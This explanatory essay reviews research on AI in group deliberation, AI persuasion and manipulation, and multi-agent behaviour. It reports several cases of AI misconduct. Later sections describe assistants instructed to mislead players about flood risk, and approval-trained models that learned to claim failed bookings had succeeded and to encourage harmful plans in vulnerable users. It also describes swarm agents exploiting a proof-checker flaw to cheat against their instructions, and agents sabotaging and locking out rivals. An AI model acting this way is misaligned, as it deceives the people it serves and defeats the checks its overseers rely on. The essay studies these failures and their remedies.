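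To measure how much weight the statements gave minority views, the researchers used a program that places a text on a line between "agree" and "disagree". On average, the minority made up 29% of a divided group. The initial statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, matching their share, and the revised statements gave them more than their share, at 0.36. But the members tended to move towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

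### Agreement on a wrong answer

A group can agree on something false. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. They say that other democratic processes share this weakness, and that the system should be part of a larger process that could include expert testimony. Many of the questions used in their experiments have no correct answer, so the experiments can't show whether mediation improves a group's judgement.

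In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) used a task with a correct answer. Groups of three chose between three candidates for a university job, and the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Each member knew some ratings that the others didn't, and each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so they could find the best one only by pooling what they knew.

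In 92 of the 138 groups, OpenAI's GPT-5 followed the chat without access to the ratings. When it judged that a message would help, it summarised the discussion, prompted a quiet member or argued against an early favourite. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of these groups, compared with 32.6% of groups without AI.

Part of this gain may come simply from more groups agreeing, because the measure counted only unanimous choices, and groups with AI were much more likely to be unanimous about any candidate, right or wrong. But discussion also seems to have improved. When the AI wrote to the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without AI. This increase would be unlikely if the AI had only hurried people into agreement.

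Agreement between language models is weaker evidence of a good answer than agreement between people. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) took 100 human groups that had worked on a logic puzzle and replaced each person with an agent that started from that person's answer. In the comparisons that best matched how people and agents took part, the agents reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people had. Whether the agents reached consensus was unrelated to whether they were right.

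That is a problem for plans to have agents deliberate for people. In *Habermolt* (2026), a follow-up to the Habermas Machine, each person has an AI representative that deliberates for them, so they don't have to keep reading, writing and coming back. The Cooperative AI Foundation's post about the project, *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, warns that agreement becomes a poor measure once a system optimises for it. The process can favour statements too bland to be useful because nobody objects to them.

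### The power to write the draft

The simulated election gives every member an equal vote, but only on statements that the model has written. If the model had never drafted "presenters", "everyone" would have beaten "nobody" by three to two, and Dev and Ella would have got their last choice even though the election was fair. Dev could ask for a compromise in his critique, but only if he thought of one.

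In a later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, Tessler and others agree that the drafts should reflect the range of opinions in the group, and note that the original system did nothing to ensure this beyond avoiding exact duplicates. They add that the ranking model may be less accurate for some people, such as those who write in non-standard English. One proposal is to show members the predicted rankings so that they can correct any errors. The system also relies on members writing what they really think, although people can gain by exaggerating, as in assistance games.

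An AI can affect a decision even if it only summarises. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people in groups of three how to divide $7,200 of real money between nine charities. In the larger of their two studies, each group held three five-minute discussions about different charities. One discussion had no AI, one had an AI that mainly summarised, and one had an AI that looked for common problems such as agreeing too early.

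Neither AI significantly increased agreement, perhaps because most groups already agreed closely without one. But the average share for one charity, the Global Fund for Women, was 3.8 percentage points lower with the summarising AI and 5.5 points lower with the other. Judging from the transcripts, this may have happened because the AI gave members' unusual proposals more prominence and made them seem more legitimate when it restated them.

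Parisi and colleagues did not design the study to test this effect, so it needs a dedicated test. If the effect is real, members would find it very hard to notice, because each group sees only its own discussion and the shift appears only in the average of many groups. People generally preferred discussions with an AI, and many said the AI made discussions more inclusive, but members did not take turns more equally than they did without it.

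### Losing direct conversation

Some critics object to the goal of consensus itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts Volpe's argument that Habermas did not want people to structure deliberation around reaching consensus, and that optimising for it may undermine their autonomy. Tessler replies in a later essay that common ground can include a shared account of a disagreement, such as "we agree on X but disagree on Y". This only partly answers Volpe, because the original system still selects the statement with the highest predicted support.

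The members also lose direct contact with each other. The essay acknowledges that private writing, though it protects them from social pressure, does little to build the trust or empathy they may need to carry out an agreement. It counters that in-person conversation excludes most of the people a decision affects, while an AI could in principle mediate between thousands.

*Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, by the think tank Demos, describes a field trial in the London borough of Camden that asked residents about adult social care. More than 1,200 people answered a short question online, and 41 of them then discussed the topic over three online sessions. Part of the discussion was audio only, to see whether people would speak more freely. The audio-only format didn't seem to be what encouraged them to speak, and several would have preferred to see each other. Demos concluded that starting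 with video had been crucial for building relationships.

Córdova and colleagues' participants also rated the AI's messages higher when it wrote to the whole group than when it wrote to each member privately, though groups did equally well either way. Some of those who received private messages disliked that everyone was getting different ones.

Public bodies also use AI for a simpler task, summarising what large numbers of people write. One example is Engaged California, a consultation that first dealt with rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Summaries alone may have shifted money between charities, so officials have reason to check them against the original comments.

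### An AI as one member among many

A mediator's role is visible, and people can reject its drafts, but an AI can also join a group as an ordinary member. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, using a picture-description game. Each group had 24 members, a mix of people and agents that used the same language model, and all of them saw the same abstract figure made of geometric pieces.

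In each of 40 rounds, the computer paired the members at random, and each partner described the figure in one sentence. They then saw each other's sentence and earned more the closer the two were in meaning. People knew that some partners might be AI, but not which ones. It didn't matter which description the group settled on, so this was a common-interest game with a huge number of equilibria.

| AI agents | People | Agreement in the last round, compared with the all-human group |
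|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | – |
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | 8.0% higher |
| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 23.1% lower |
| 12 (50%) | 12 | 14.5% lower |
| 18 (75%) | 6 | 4.3% higher |

Groups with three agents and groups with 18 agreed about equally well, but on very different descriptions. The final vocabulary included "rabbit" and "sit" with three agents, but was mostly words like "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" with 18. Chen and colleagues scored, from 0 to 1, how strongly each description compared the figure to something in the real world. The average was 0.80 with three agents and 0.05 with 18.

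The researchers also traced where the final descriptions came from. For each word and each broader idea that lasted to the end, they checked whether people or agents had used it more in the first three rounds after it appeared. The resulting score allows for the number of agents, so 50% means agents contributed in proportion to their numbers. With 18 agents, the score for ideas was 100%, meaning people had used none of the lasting ideas in those early rounds.

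With eight agents, the score was 61% for words but only about 36% for ideas. The score already adjusts for the agents' one-third share of the group, so they had somewhat more than their share of influence on the group's wording and less than their share on its ideas. Chen and colleagues compare the 61% with the one-third share, which overstates the agents' influence.

### Why the agents' descriptions spread

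Although no agent was trying to persuade anyone, the agents had an advantage because they began with similar descriptions and changed them little. Copies of one model tend to describe a figure in the same way, while 24 people may start with 24 different ideas. In the first half of the game, people also copied their partners more than the agents did.

The number of agents mattered because partners were paired at random. In the group with three agents, a person met an agent in about five of the 40 rounds, so the agents' descriptions had little influence on people. The agents met people in more than 90% of their rounds and did best by adapting to them. With 18 agents, a person met an agent in about 31 rounds and earned the most by writing as the agents did. With 12 people and 12 agents, a partner was about equally likely to be either, so neither side had a clear reason to adapt to the other.

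After the game, people reviewed some of their rounds and said how willing they would be to adopt their partner's description. They were less willing when they thought the partner was an AI, which resembles the machine penalty, but more willing when the description was close to what the rest of the group was writing. The reluctance towards AI partners disappeared in the group with 18 agents, but the six people in that group agreed with their group's final description less than people in the group with three agents did.

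Chen and colleagues then changed the agents' behaviour in groups of eight agents and 16 people. When they told the agents to imitate their partners, agreement didn't change significantly, but the ratio of the agents' influence on ideas to their influence on words fell by 43%. When they told the agents to stick to their own descriptions, agreement fell by a further 9.6% and the ratio more than doubled. The ratio can also rise because influence on words has fallen, so this increase doesn't show that these agents had more influence overall.

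In another group, the researchers used a smaller model that couldn't keep its descriptions consistent. Agreement recovered to slightly above the all-human level, because the people could converge among themselves. A more capable model can therefore make it harder for a group to agree if it keeps using a description that the people don't share.

### One group for each proportion

The study's supplement lists 24, 21, 16, 12 and 6 people for the five proportions, so each row of the table describes a single group. This makes the results much less certain than the statistical tests suggest, because the tests treat the members as independent even though they had been copying each other for 40 rounds. If a few people happen to think of a rabbit early on, the whole group may settle sooner. A second all-human group might have ended 8% above or below the first by chance.

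The rise in agreement with three agents and the recovery with 18 each depend on one group. There is somewhat more evidence for the drop when a third of the members are agents, because three groups with that proportion and the same model agreed poorly, including the groups with imitative and stubborn agents. All the agents came from one family of models, and all the people came from Chinese universities and wrote in English about the same figure. Other groups might need more or fewer agents before the agents' ideas take over.

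### Who is following whom

A high level of agreement doesn't show whether the people or the AI led, since three agents and 18 agents produced nearly the same level. A better test is to change either the people's opinions or the model and see whether the result changes. If the AI is following the group, the result should change with the people's opinions but stay much the same with a different model. If the group is following the AI, a different model should lead to a different result.

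The Habermas Machine's revised statements moved towards members who had criticised the first version, and 96% of its statements fell within the range of the members' opinions. But the researchers measured that range only on a scale from "agree" to "disagree". A statement in the middle of that scale could appear neutral and still change the terms of the debate, for example by presenting the voting age as a question of maturity when the members had been writing about fairness.

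Tessler and colleagues also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them opinions tended to shift in the same direction across groups. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK rose from 39% to 51%. Habermas's theory would predict this kind of convergence, but a mediator that nudged every group the same way could also produce it.

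The researchers checked whether groups moved further towards a position when more of the machine's statements leaned towards it. They found no significant link, but the estimate was positive and imprecise, so a moderate effect remains possible. They could learn more by giving the same opinions to mediators built on different models and comparing how people's views change.

In the description game, the equivalent test would use agents that naturally see animals in abstract figures. If a group with 18 of them settled on a rabbit, that would be strong evidence that the people were following the agents. A group with AI members can also borrow a step from the Habermas Machine and have everyone write down their own view before any AI contributes. The members can then compare the final agreement with their original views and ask where any new ideas came from.

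## AI assistants that persuade a group to cooperate or to free-ride

In the picture-description game, AI agents changed how people described a figure without trying to persuade anyone. *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) tested some assistants instructed to persuade group members to give more to a common pool, and others instructed to persuade them to give less.

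The 1,283 participants played 307 games, usually in groups of five, in which they had to prevent an imaginary flood. In each of a game's five rounds, every player received 10 tokens and decided how many to contribute. If the group's total reached six tokens per player (30 for a full group), there was no flood, and players kept the tokens they had held back, worth five cents each. If the total fell short, there was an 80% chance of a flood, which wiped out everyone's earnings for the round. Players saw the group's total but not who had given what, and they couldn't talk to one another.

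### Informing, persuading, deceiving and manipulating

Suppose Ana is about to contribute six tokens, and her assistant sends her one of these messages:

- "The group needs 30 tokens and got 31 last round." If this is accurate and the assistant isn't steering her towards a particular choice, it is informing her.
- "Give seven, because somebody usually gives too little." The assistant is persuading her. It is after a particular choice, but it offers a reason that she can examine and reject, which is how Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion.
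- "The other four have promised to give eight each." If the assistant knows that they haven't, it is deceiving her, which means causing her to hold a false belief in order to gain by it.
- "Last week a group fell short and lost nothing." This may well be true, since one shortfall in five does no damage. But if the assistant picked that group so that Ana would think shortfalls are usually safe, it is deceiving her with a true statement.
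- "How will you feel if the others lose everything because of you?" This makes no claim about the game. If it works through guilt alone, it is manipulation. It is also the hardest case to classify, because the harm to the others is a good reason to give more.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give a similar example of a misleading truth. Someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about real crashes. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation, and they identify four properties that definitions of manipulation draw on:

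- Incentive: influencing people in this way increases the system's reward in training.
- Intent: the system acts as if it were planning how the influence will serve some objective, and not just by chance.
- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: the person ends up worse off than they would otherwise have been.

Researchers disagree about which of these are necessary. Carroll and colleagues describe one definition that requires the manipulator to act intentionally and covertly, and another that requires only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it. A third leaves out intent and depends on whether the system benefits and bypasses the person's reasoning. Harm is hard to include because people disagree about which changes in someone's beliefs are bad. Some researchers avoid that problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation,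 but that would include a program that teaches maths.

Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. In their view, influence that a person knows about is persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if they don't. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, agree that covertness is a useful sign of manipulation but warn that relying on it can backfire. A colleague who sulks openly until Ana gives in isn't hiding the pressure, but also isn't giving her a reason to agree.

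Møller and colleagues' cooperative assistants show why the choice of definition matters. They were instructed to influence players "subtly". For some players, this meant presenting contributing as insurance against losing everything, which is a fair argument. For others, it meant using subtle guilt about letting the team down. Players earned slightly more on average with these assistants than without them, so a definition that requires harm would probably exclude the assistants, while one based on covertness might include them.

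The size of an effect doesn't show which kind of influence caused it. In an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, *Just the Facts* (2026) found that an AI lowered belief by 11.6 points when it supplied relevant facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade. An AI told to persuade lowered belief by about as much, but one told to persuade without evidence lowered it by only 3.8 points.

### What the assistants changed

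Møller and colleagues compared six conditions. In the control condition, players had 30 seconds to make a single decision. In the other five, they made a pledge, received a message or talked to an assistant, and then made a final decision. The message was one of five fixed texts in favour of high contributions. Conversations with an assistant lasted at least 30 seconds and took place in every round.

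Half of the AI groups had personalised assistants. Before the game, participants took a short test of how they would divide money between themselves and a stranger, which classified most of them as cooperative or individualistic. A personalised selfish assistant would tell a cooperative player that others were exploiting them, and would tell an individualistic player that every token they contributed was money lost. All the selfish assistants had instructions to play down the risk of a flood.

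| Condition | Rounds in which the group reached the threshold (of 5) | Average contribution | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.75 | 6.30 | $0.68 |
| Static message | 3.76 | 6.35 | $0.70 |
| Cooperative AI | 4.29 | 6.62 | $0.72 |
| Cooperative AI, personalised | 4.20 | 6.57 | $0.71 |
| Selfish AI | 2.54 | 5.62 | $0.54 |
| Selfish AI, personalised | 2.04 | 5.41 | $0.49 |

The cooperative assistants added about half a successful round per game, while the selfish ones took away 1.2 rounds, or 1.7 with personalisation. The selfish assistants' stated purpose was to maximise each player's own earnings, but players who had the personalised version earned 28% less than the control group.

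Control players had no second decision, so some of the difference between them and players who talked to an assistant could come from having more time and a chance to reconsider. That probably isn't the main cause, since players who saw the static message also decided twice and did almost exactly as well as the control group. But no group talked to a neutral assistant, which would have been the best baseline. The cleanest comparison is between the two kinds of assistant, because only their instructions differed. Groups with a personalised cooperative assistant succeeded in about twice as many rounds as those with a personalised selfish one.

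The assistants tended to move people away from their usual inclinations. Among players with a cooperative profile, only the selfish assistants noticeably changed contributions. Individualistic players gave significantly more than the control group only when they had the personalised cooperative assistant. Selfish assistants can therefore do the most damage among cooperative players, whose contributions the group relies on.

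### How a few players can sink a group

If all five players give six tokens, they reach exactly 30 and each keeps four. Suppose the assistant persuades Ana and Ben to give only four each. The total falls to 26, and there is an 80% chance that all five lose the tokens they kept. Ana and Ben each hold back six tokens but have only a 20% chance of keeping them, so they average 1.2. The other three average 0.8. Because of the advice, Ana and Ben each end up with 2.8 fewer tokens on average, and the three players who ignored or never heard it each end up with 3.2 fewer.

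Real groups gave little more than they needed to succeed. At the control group's average contribution, five players give a total of 31.5 tokens, so the group fails if one of them gives two fewer. The selfish assistants typically suggested cutting a pledge by two or three tokens. With the cooperative assistant that wasn't personalised, the average total was 33.1 tokens, so a group could still succeed after one such cut but not two.

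What Ana should do depends on what she expects from the others. If they give 24 between them, she can make the round safe by giving six, and she keeps four. If she gives nothing, she keeps all 10 tokens with a probability of 20%, which is worth two on average. Writing g for the number of tokens the group still needs, she should supply them if

10 − g > 0.2 × 10,

so g has to be below eight. The other four must therefore give more than 22 tokens, or 5.5 each. If Ana is sure that they will give less than that, she does best to give nothing.

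This makes trust easy to undermine. Five players are in equilibrium if they all give six or if they all give nothing, but they average four tokens each in the first case and two in the second. The personalised selfish assistants tried to make cooperative players doubt that others would contribute. Since everyone in the group had a selfish assistant, these warnings could be self-fulfilling.

### Why the selfish effect lasted longer

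The assistants and static messages continued in every round, but the cooperative effect faded after the first round. The selfish effect was larger and remained significant throughout the game. As in the picture-description study, the significance tests on contributions treat group members as independent, so the later results are less certain than they look.

Part of the asymmetry comes from the design. Control groups succeeded in 3.75 of five rounds, so an assistant could add at most 1.25 successful rounds but take away all 3.75. The selfish assistants also suggested larger changes, with cuts of two or three tokens, while the cooperative ones usually suggested adding one. A cooperative assistant that asked for three more tokens might have had a larger effect, or met more resistance.

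The game itself probably contributed too. When persuasion to cooperate works and a group gives more than it needs, each member has a reason to give less next time. One participant reasoned that since the group had reached 31 when they gave eight, seven might still be enough. A shortfall, on the other hand, reduces trust. Another participant was unhappy that people had "contributed way less last time" and decided to stick with five, which is less than a fair share. Once players expect too little from each other, giving less is a sensible response, even without much persuasion from the selfish assistant. Møller and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they could do so by stopping the assistants after the first round and seeing whether contributions recover.

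### How persuasive AI is outside the game

Møller and colleagues compared assistants to fixed messages but not to human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did, 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did, and 8.2 points more than randomly chosen members of the public did.

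The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing errors. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their partner had made things up.

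In the last of these experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Donating money is closer to contributing tokens than changing an opinion is, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), as evidence that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated.

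These effects also faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They found no detectable effect on new donations after about four and a half months. Cooperation in the flood game may therefore have faded partly because the effects of persuasion generally fade. If so, the result that needs a special explanation is why selfishness persisted.

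A field experiment suggests that AI persuasion is much weaker when people are using a chatbot for other purposes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

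The two conditions differed in how much persuasion people received as well as in whether it was hidden, since a chatbot can't argue about a policy that its user never mentions. The comparison therefore can't show that hidden arguments are harmless. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger because real chatbots can't force people into conversations about a policy. Tadepalli (2026) likewise argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects in studies haven't appeared in the real world.

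The flood game is more like the survey experiments than like ordinary chatbot use, because its players had to listen to an assistant just before every decision. A campaign would struggle to arrange that, but an assistant built into a group's budgeting or calendar software might be able to advise every member this way every day.

### Manipulation that nobody asked for

Møller and colleagues made their assistants selfish through written instructions. A developer can also produce a manipulative assistant by accident, because training a model to earn users' approval can reward deception.

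*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with small language models and simulated users who gave a thumbs up or down. In one task, the model had to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to react badly when they were told about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

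In simulated therapy conversations, only 2% of users were designed to respond well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from details of their background and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the data stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model then discouraged users from booking, which was harder to detect.

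The more recent *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a model can't distinguish users who want flattery from those who don't. Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained a model on the reactions of simulated users and varied the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then gave the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

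For every 10-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training, the model cleared another 3% to 4% of the writers at fault. It still distinguished at-fault writers from the others as well as before, but it had lowered its standard for everyone. Asking for honesty barely helped. Including validation-seekers in training made the model clear at-fault writers 11 percentage points more often when they asked for honesty and 13 points more often when they asked for nothing. When users stated their goal during training, the model mainly flattered those who wanted flattery, much as Williams and colleagues had found. Group members who want praise could make a shared assistant less candid with the rest.

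Such behaviour may also have sources other than approval. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that training a model purely to persuade can produce misaligned behaviour that nobody requested, though safeguards can reduce it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting evidence about whether models already tend to agree with users before any training on feedback. The problem has also appeared outside simulations. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) notes that OpenAI has withdrawn updates that made its models too flattering.

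Nobody has yet trained an assistant on approval in the flood game, but one trained on players' ratings would probably learn to recommend lower pledges, even if its developer wanted to prevent floods. Players objected more to suggestions that they raise their pledges than to suggestions that they lower them. The ratings would also leave out other people affected by the advice. If Ana likes the advice to give four tokens, she can rate it highly before the flood arrives, while the four people who share the loss have no conversation to rate. A developer could reduce this problem by rating the advice on the whole group's result.

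### What could protect a group

Telling people they are talking to an AI does little to protect them from persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no label and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. When people also saw the chatbot's goal and instructions, including the instruction to hide its goal, support rose by only 6.3 points.

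An AI label may even make people easier to persuade if they would otherwise have taken the AI for a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which every participant talked to an AI, but some believed it was human. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and were persuaded more. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, disclosing the goal made people argue back more. The AI label also reduced cooperation in the repeated games.

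Disclosing an assistant's goal would probably weaken a cooperative assistant's influence as well as a selfish one's, and people may stop noticing a warning they see every day. Disclosure also depends on the developer knowing the goal. Williams and colleagues' model had no instruction to mislead anyone, so its developer would have had nothing to disclose.

Limits on personalisation would address only part of the problem. Without access to players' profiles, the selfish assistant did about 70% as much damage to groups' success as it did with them. Personalisation didn't make the cooperative assistant more effective over the whole game. Evidence from other research is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive and another that found only small effects. A ban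 on stored profiles also wouldn't stop a model from inferring personal details during the conversation.

Independent advice seems more promising for a group, although none of these experiments tested it. In the flood game, every player's assistant had the same aim. A second assistant, from a developer with no stake in the outcome, could have pointed out that a pledge of four would probably leave the group short. That assistant would have to be truly independent. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could tilt public arguments by choosing which positions their models will defend, and two assistants built on the same model might share the same bias. A simpler measure would be to show everyone the advice each member receives. If Ana, Ben and Carla could see that their assistants had told each of them that the other two were free-riding, they would have good reason to distrust all three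 messages.

### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some manipulative AI outright. Article 5(1)(a) applies to selling, deploying or using an AI system when all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Their objective or effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
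3. As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them, to another person or to a group.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A separate ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that cause significant harm by exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

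The selfish assistants in the flood game would probably meet the first three conditions, at least where they misled players about the risk. They would not meet the fourth, because the average loss was less than 20 cents. If a real town relied on similar advice about its flood defences, the harm could easily be significant. Much of it would fall on people who had never spoken to the assistant, but the law counts harm to others too. Ordinary persuasion remains legal, even when it is very effective, as does manipulation that does little harm.

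It is less clear whether the Act covers manipulation that a model learned by accident. The second condition covers effects as well as objectives, and the Act's preamble says that a company need not have intended the harm. But the word "purposefully" in the first condition suggests that some person or system must have had a purpose. Franklin and colleagues, writing before the Act was final, proposed looking for a systematic pattern in the system's behaviour. By that test, the model that picked out the vulnerable 2% would qualify. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that courts could infer intention from the designer's aims, the product's purpose or its foreseeable effects. Given the experiments on user approval, a developer who trains an assistant only on thumbs-up ratings would find it difficult to argue that the resulting manipulation was unforeseeable.

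The Act's transparency rule is much broader but weaker. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI. It doesn't require them to disclose what a chatbot is meant to persuade people to do, which was the only information that reduced persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. EU rules require political advertisers to name their sponsors, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose a similar rule for persuasive chatbots, with audits to check that the stated purpose is the real one.

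## One hundred agents with a shared message board

The AI Act's disclosure rule covers AI systems that talk to people. But agents also send one another messages that the people they work for may never read. In September 2026, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, which describes what happened when 100 agents could talk freely while working on the same problems.

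*Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a detailed account. All the agents ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures, ranging from simple exercises to unsolved problems, and wrote their proofs in a language that a computer can check. They could post on a public board, send each other direct messages, and read a shared library. The system added each proof to the library once the checking program accepted it. Agents could also send bug reports and complaints to the organisers.

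According to tbreak, a technology site, the agents had the same core instructions, which described them as peers at a scientific conference. They were supposed to collaborate, but they were also competing, because the first agent to submit an accepted proof claimed that problem permanently. The instructions forbade cheating and warned that the organisers would detect any attempt and give it no credit.

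### How the cheating spread

The agents honestly solved 37 problems in the first 57 minutes. Then one of them found a flaw in the checking program that made it accept false proofs. Within another 27 minutes, agents had used false proofs to get the other 34 problems marked as solved.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* attributes most of the spread to the library. Agents that went there to study good technique found false proofs, worked out why the program had accepted them, and copied the method. Later, agents also passed it on in direct messages. The researchers sorted the agents into four groups:

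| Response to the flaw | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Cheated outright | 9% |
| Hesitated or refused at first, then cheated | 5% |
| Refused to cheat and objected | 24% |
| Did not notice | 62% |

Of the agents that knew about the flaw, nearly two thirds objected to using it.

The agents that changed their minds had two main reasons. One agent had taken the warning seriously until it saw false proofs enter the library without consequences, and then wrote that the threat "now appears to be a bluff". Others found that honest work was no longer worthwhile, because a cheating agent could claim a problem while they were still working on a proof.

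The threat was in effect a bluff, because the organisers had announced that they would detect every attempt to cheat and they didn't. The organisers therefore broke the first commitment here, unlike in Diplomacy, where agents broke promises to each other. The threatened penalty was also weak, because an agent that can't solve a problem gets no credit for it anyway and so loses nothing by trying to cheat.

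Suppose instead that an agent also loses credit for k earlier problems if the organisers catch it, which they do with probability q. Cheating on one more problem then gains it 1 − q on average and costs it qk, so honesty pays better when

k > (1 − q)/q.

k has to be above one if the organisers catch half of all attempts, and above four if they catch only one in five. This assumes that agents weigh credit in this way, as the ones that changed their minds seem to have done.

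### Why the objections failed

The agents that objected used the same channels as those that cheated. One agent, prover-beta, examined the library, told three peers by direct message that they had been swindled, and demanded disqualifications. It then refused to prove anything more until the organisers restored integrity. Another, prover-rho, confirmed that the flaw was real but chose not to exploit it. It posted a warning on the public board, filed a bug report and quit. Several agents, including some that had cheated, proposed repairs to the checking program.

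By the time the warning appeared on the board, cheats had already claimed all the problems, according to the warning itself. The complaints went to a feedback channel that the researchers didn't read until after the run. The objectors also had no way to dispute a claim, remove a false proof from the library or penalise a cheat. The sanctions they did have mostly hurt their own side. By refusing to work, prover-beta left more problems for the cheats, much as a player who stops contributing to a common pot also hurts the other contributors.

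The complaints were relevant, true and clear, but they achieved nothing because nobody with the power to respond heard them in time. Paglieri and colleagues call this "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity", meaning that the agents could recognise cheating but had no way to stop it.

One objector suspected that the problems were a test of alignment. The Next Web says this suspicion was correct, but also reports that nobody had set out to test whether agents would cheat. If many objectors suspected a test, their behaviour is weaker evidence of what they would do in ordinary work.

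### The case for open channels and sanctions

Paglieri and colleagues draw on Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage commons. Commons are shared resources, such as fisheries and pastures, that careless use can ruin. On this view, the library is a commons, and its users need rules, a way to change them and a way to enforce them. Graduated sanctions start small and become heavier if someone keeps breaking the rules. For example, an agent in the swarm might lose credit for its first false proof and access to the library after its second. Collective-choice rules give those who have to follow the rules a say in making them, so the agents might, for example, vote on whether to reopen a problem.

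The Indian Express quotes the paper's argument that taking away agents' legitimate channels only encourages the agents to set up unmonitored ones. Developers should instead offer channels that agents want to use and people can audit. The channels that spread the cheating also let the objectors discover it and organise against it.

The swarm's library and its pool of unsolved problems both resemble commons. False entries pollute the library, and each problem an agent claims depletes the pool, much as fishing depletes a fish stock. Removing false proofs would clean up the library, but the organisers would also have to reopen the problems to restore the pool. They could have eased the race to claim problems by leaving each one open until someone had checked the winning proof.

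Sanctions may work less well on agents than on villagers who will be neighbours for decades. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out that agents have no reputation to lose and no colleagues who remember them. Exclusion matters little to an agent whose run ends in an hour.

Agents could also misuse the power to punish. Anthropic gave three copies of a model conflicting instructions about the same piece of software, without telling them about each other. All the models it tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and began sabotaging them. In many runs, one agent won by locking the others out. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. Agents with the power to delete a rival's false proofs could also use it to delete genuine ones. It would be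 safer to let agents freeze a disputed entry and leave the decision to a person.

### Would removing the channels have stopped it?

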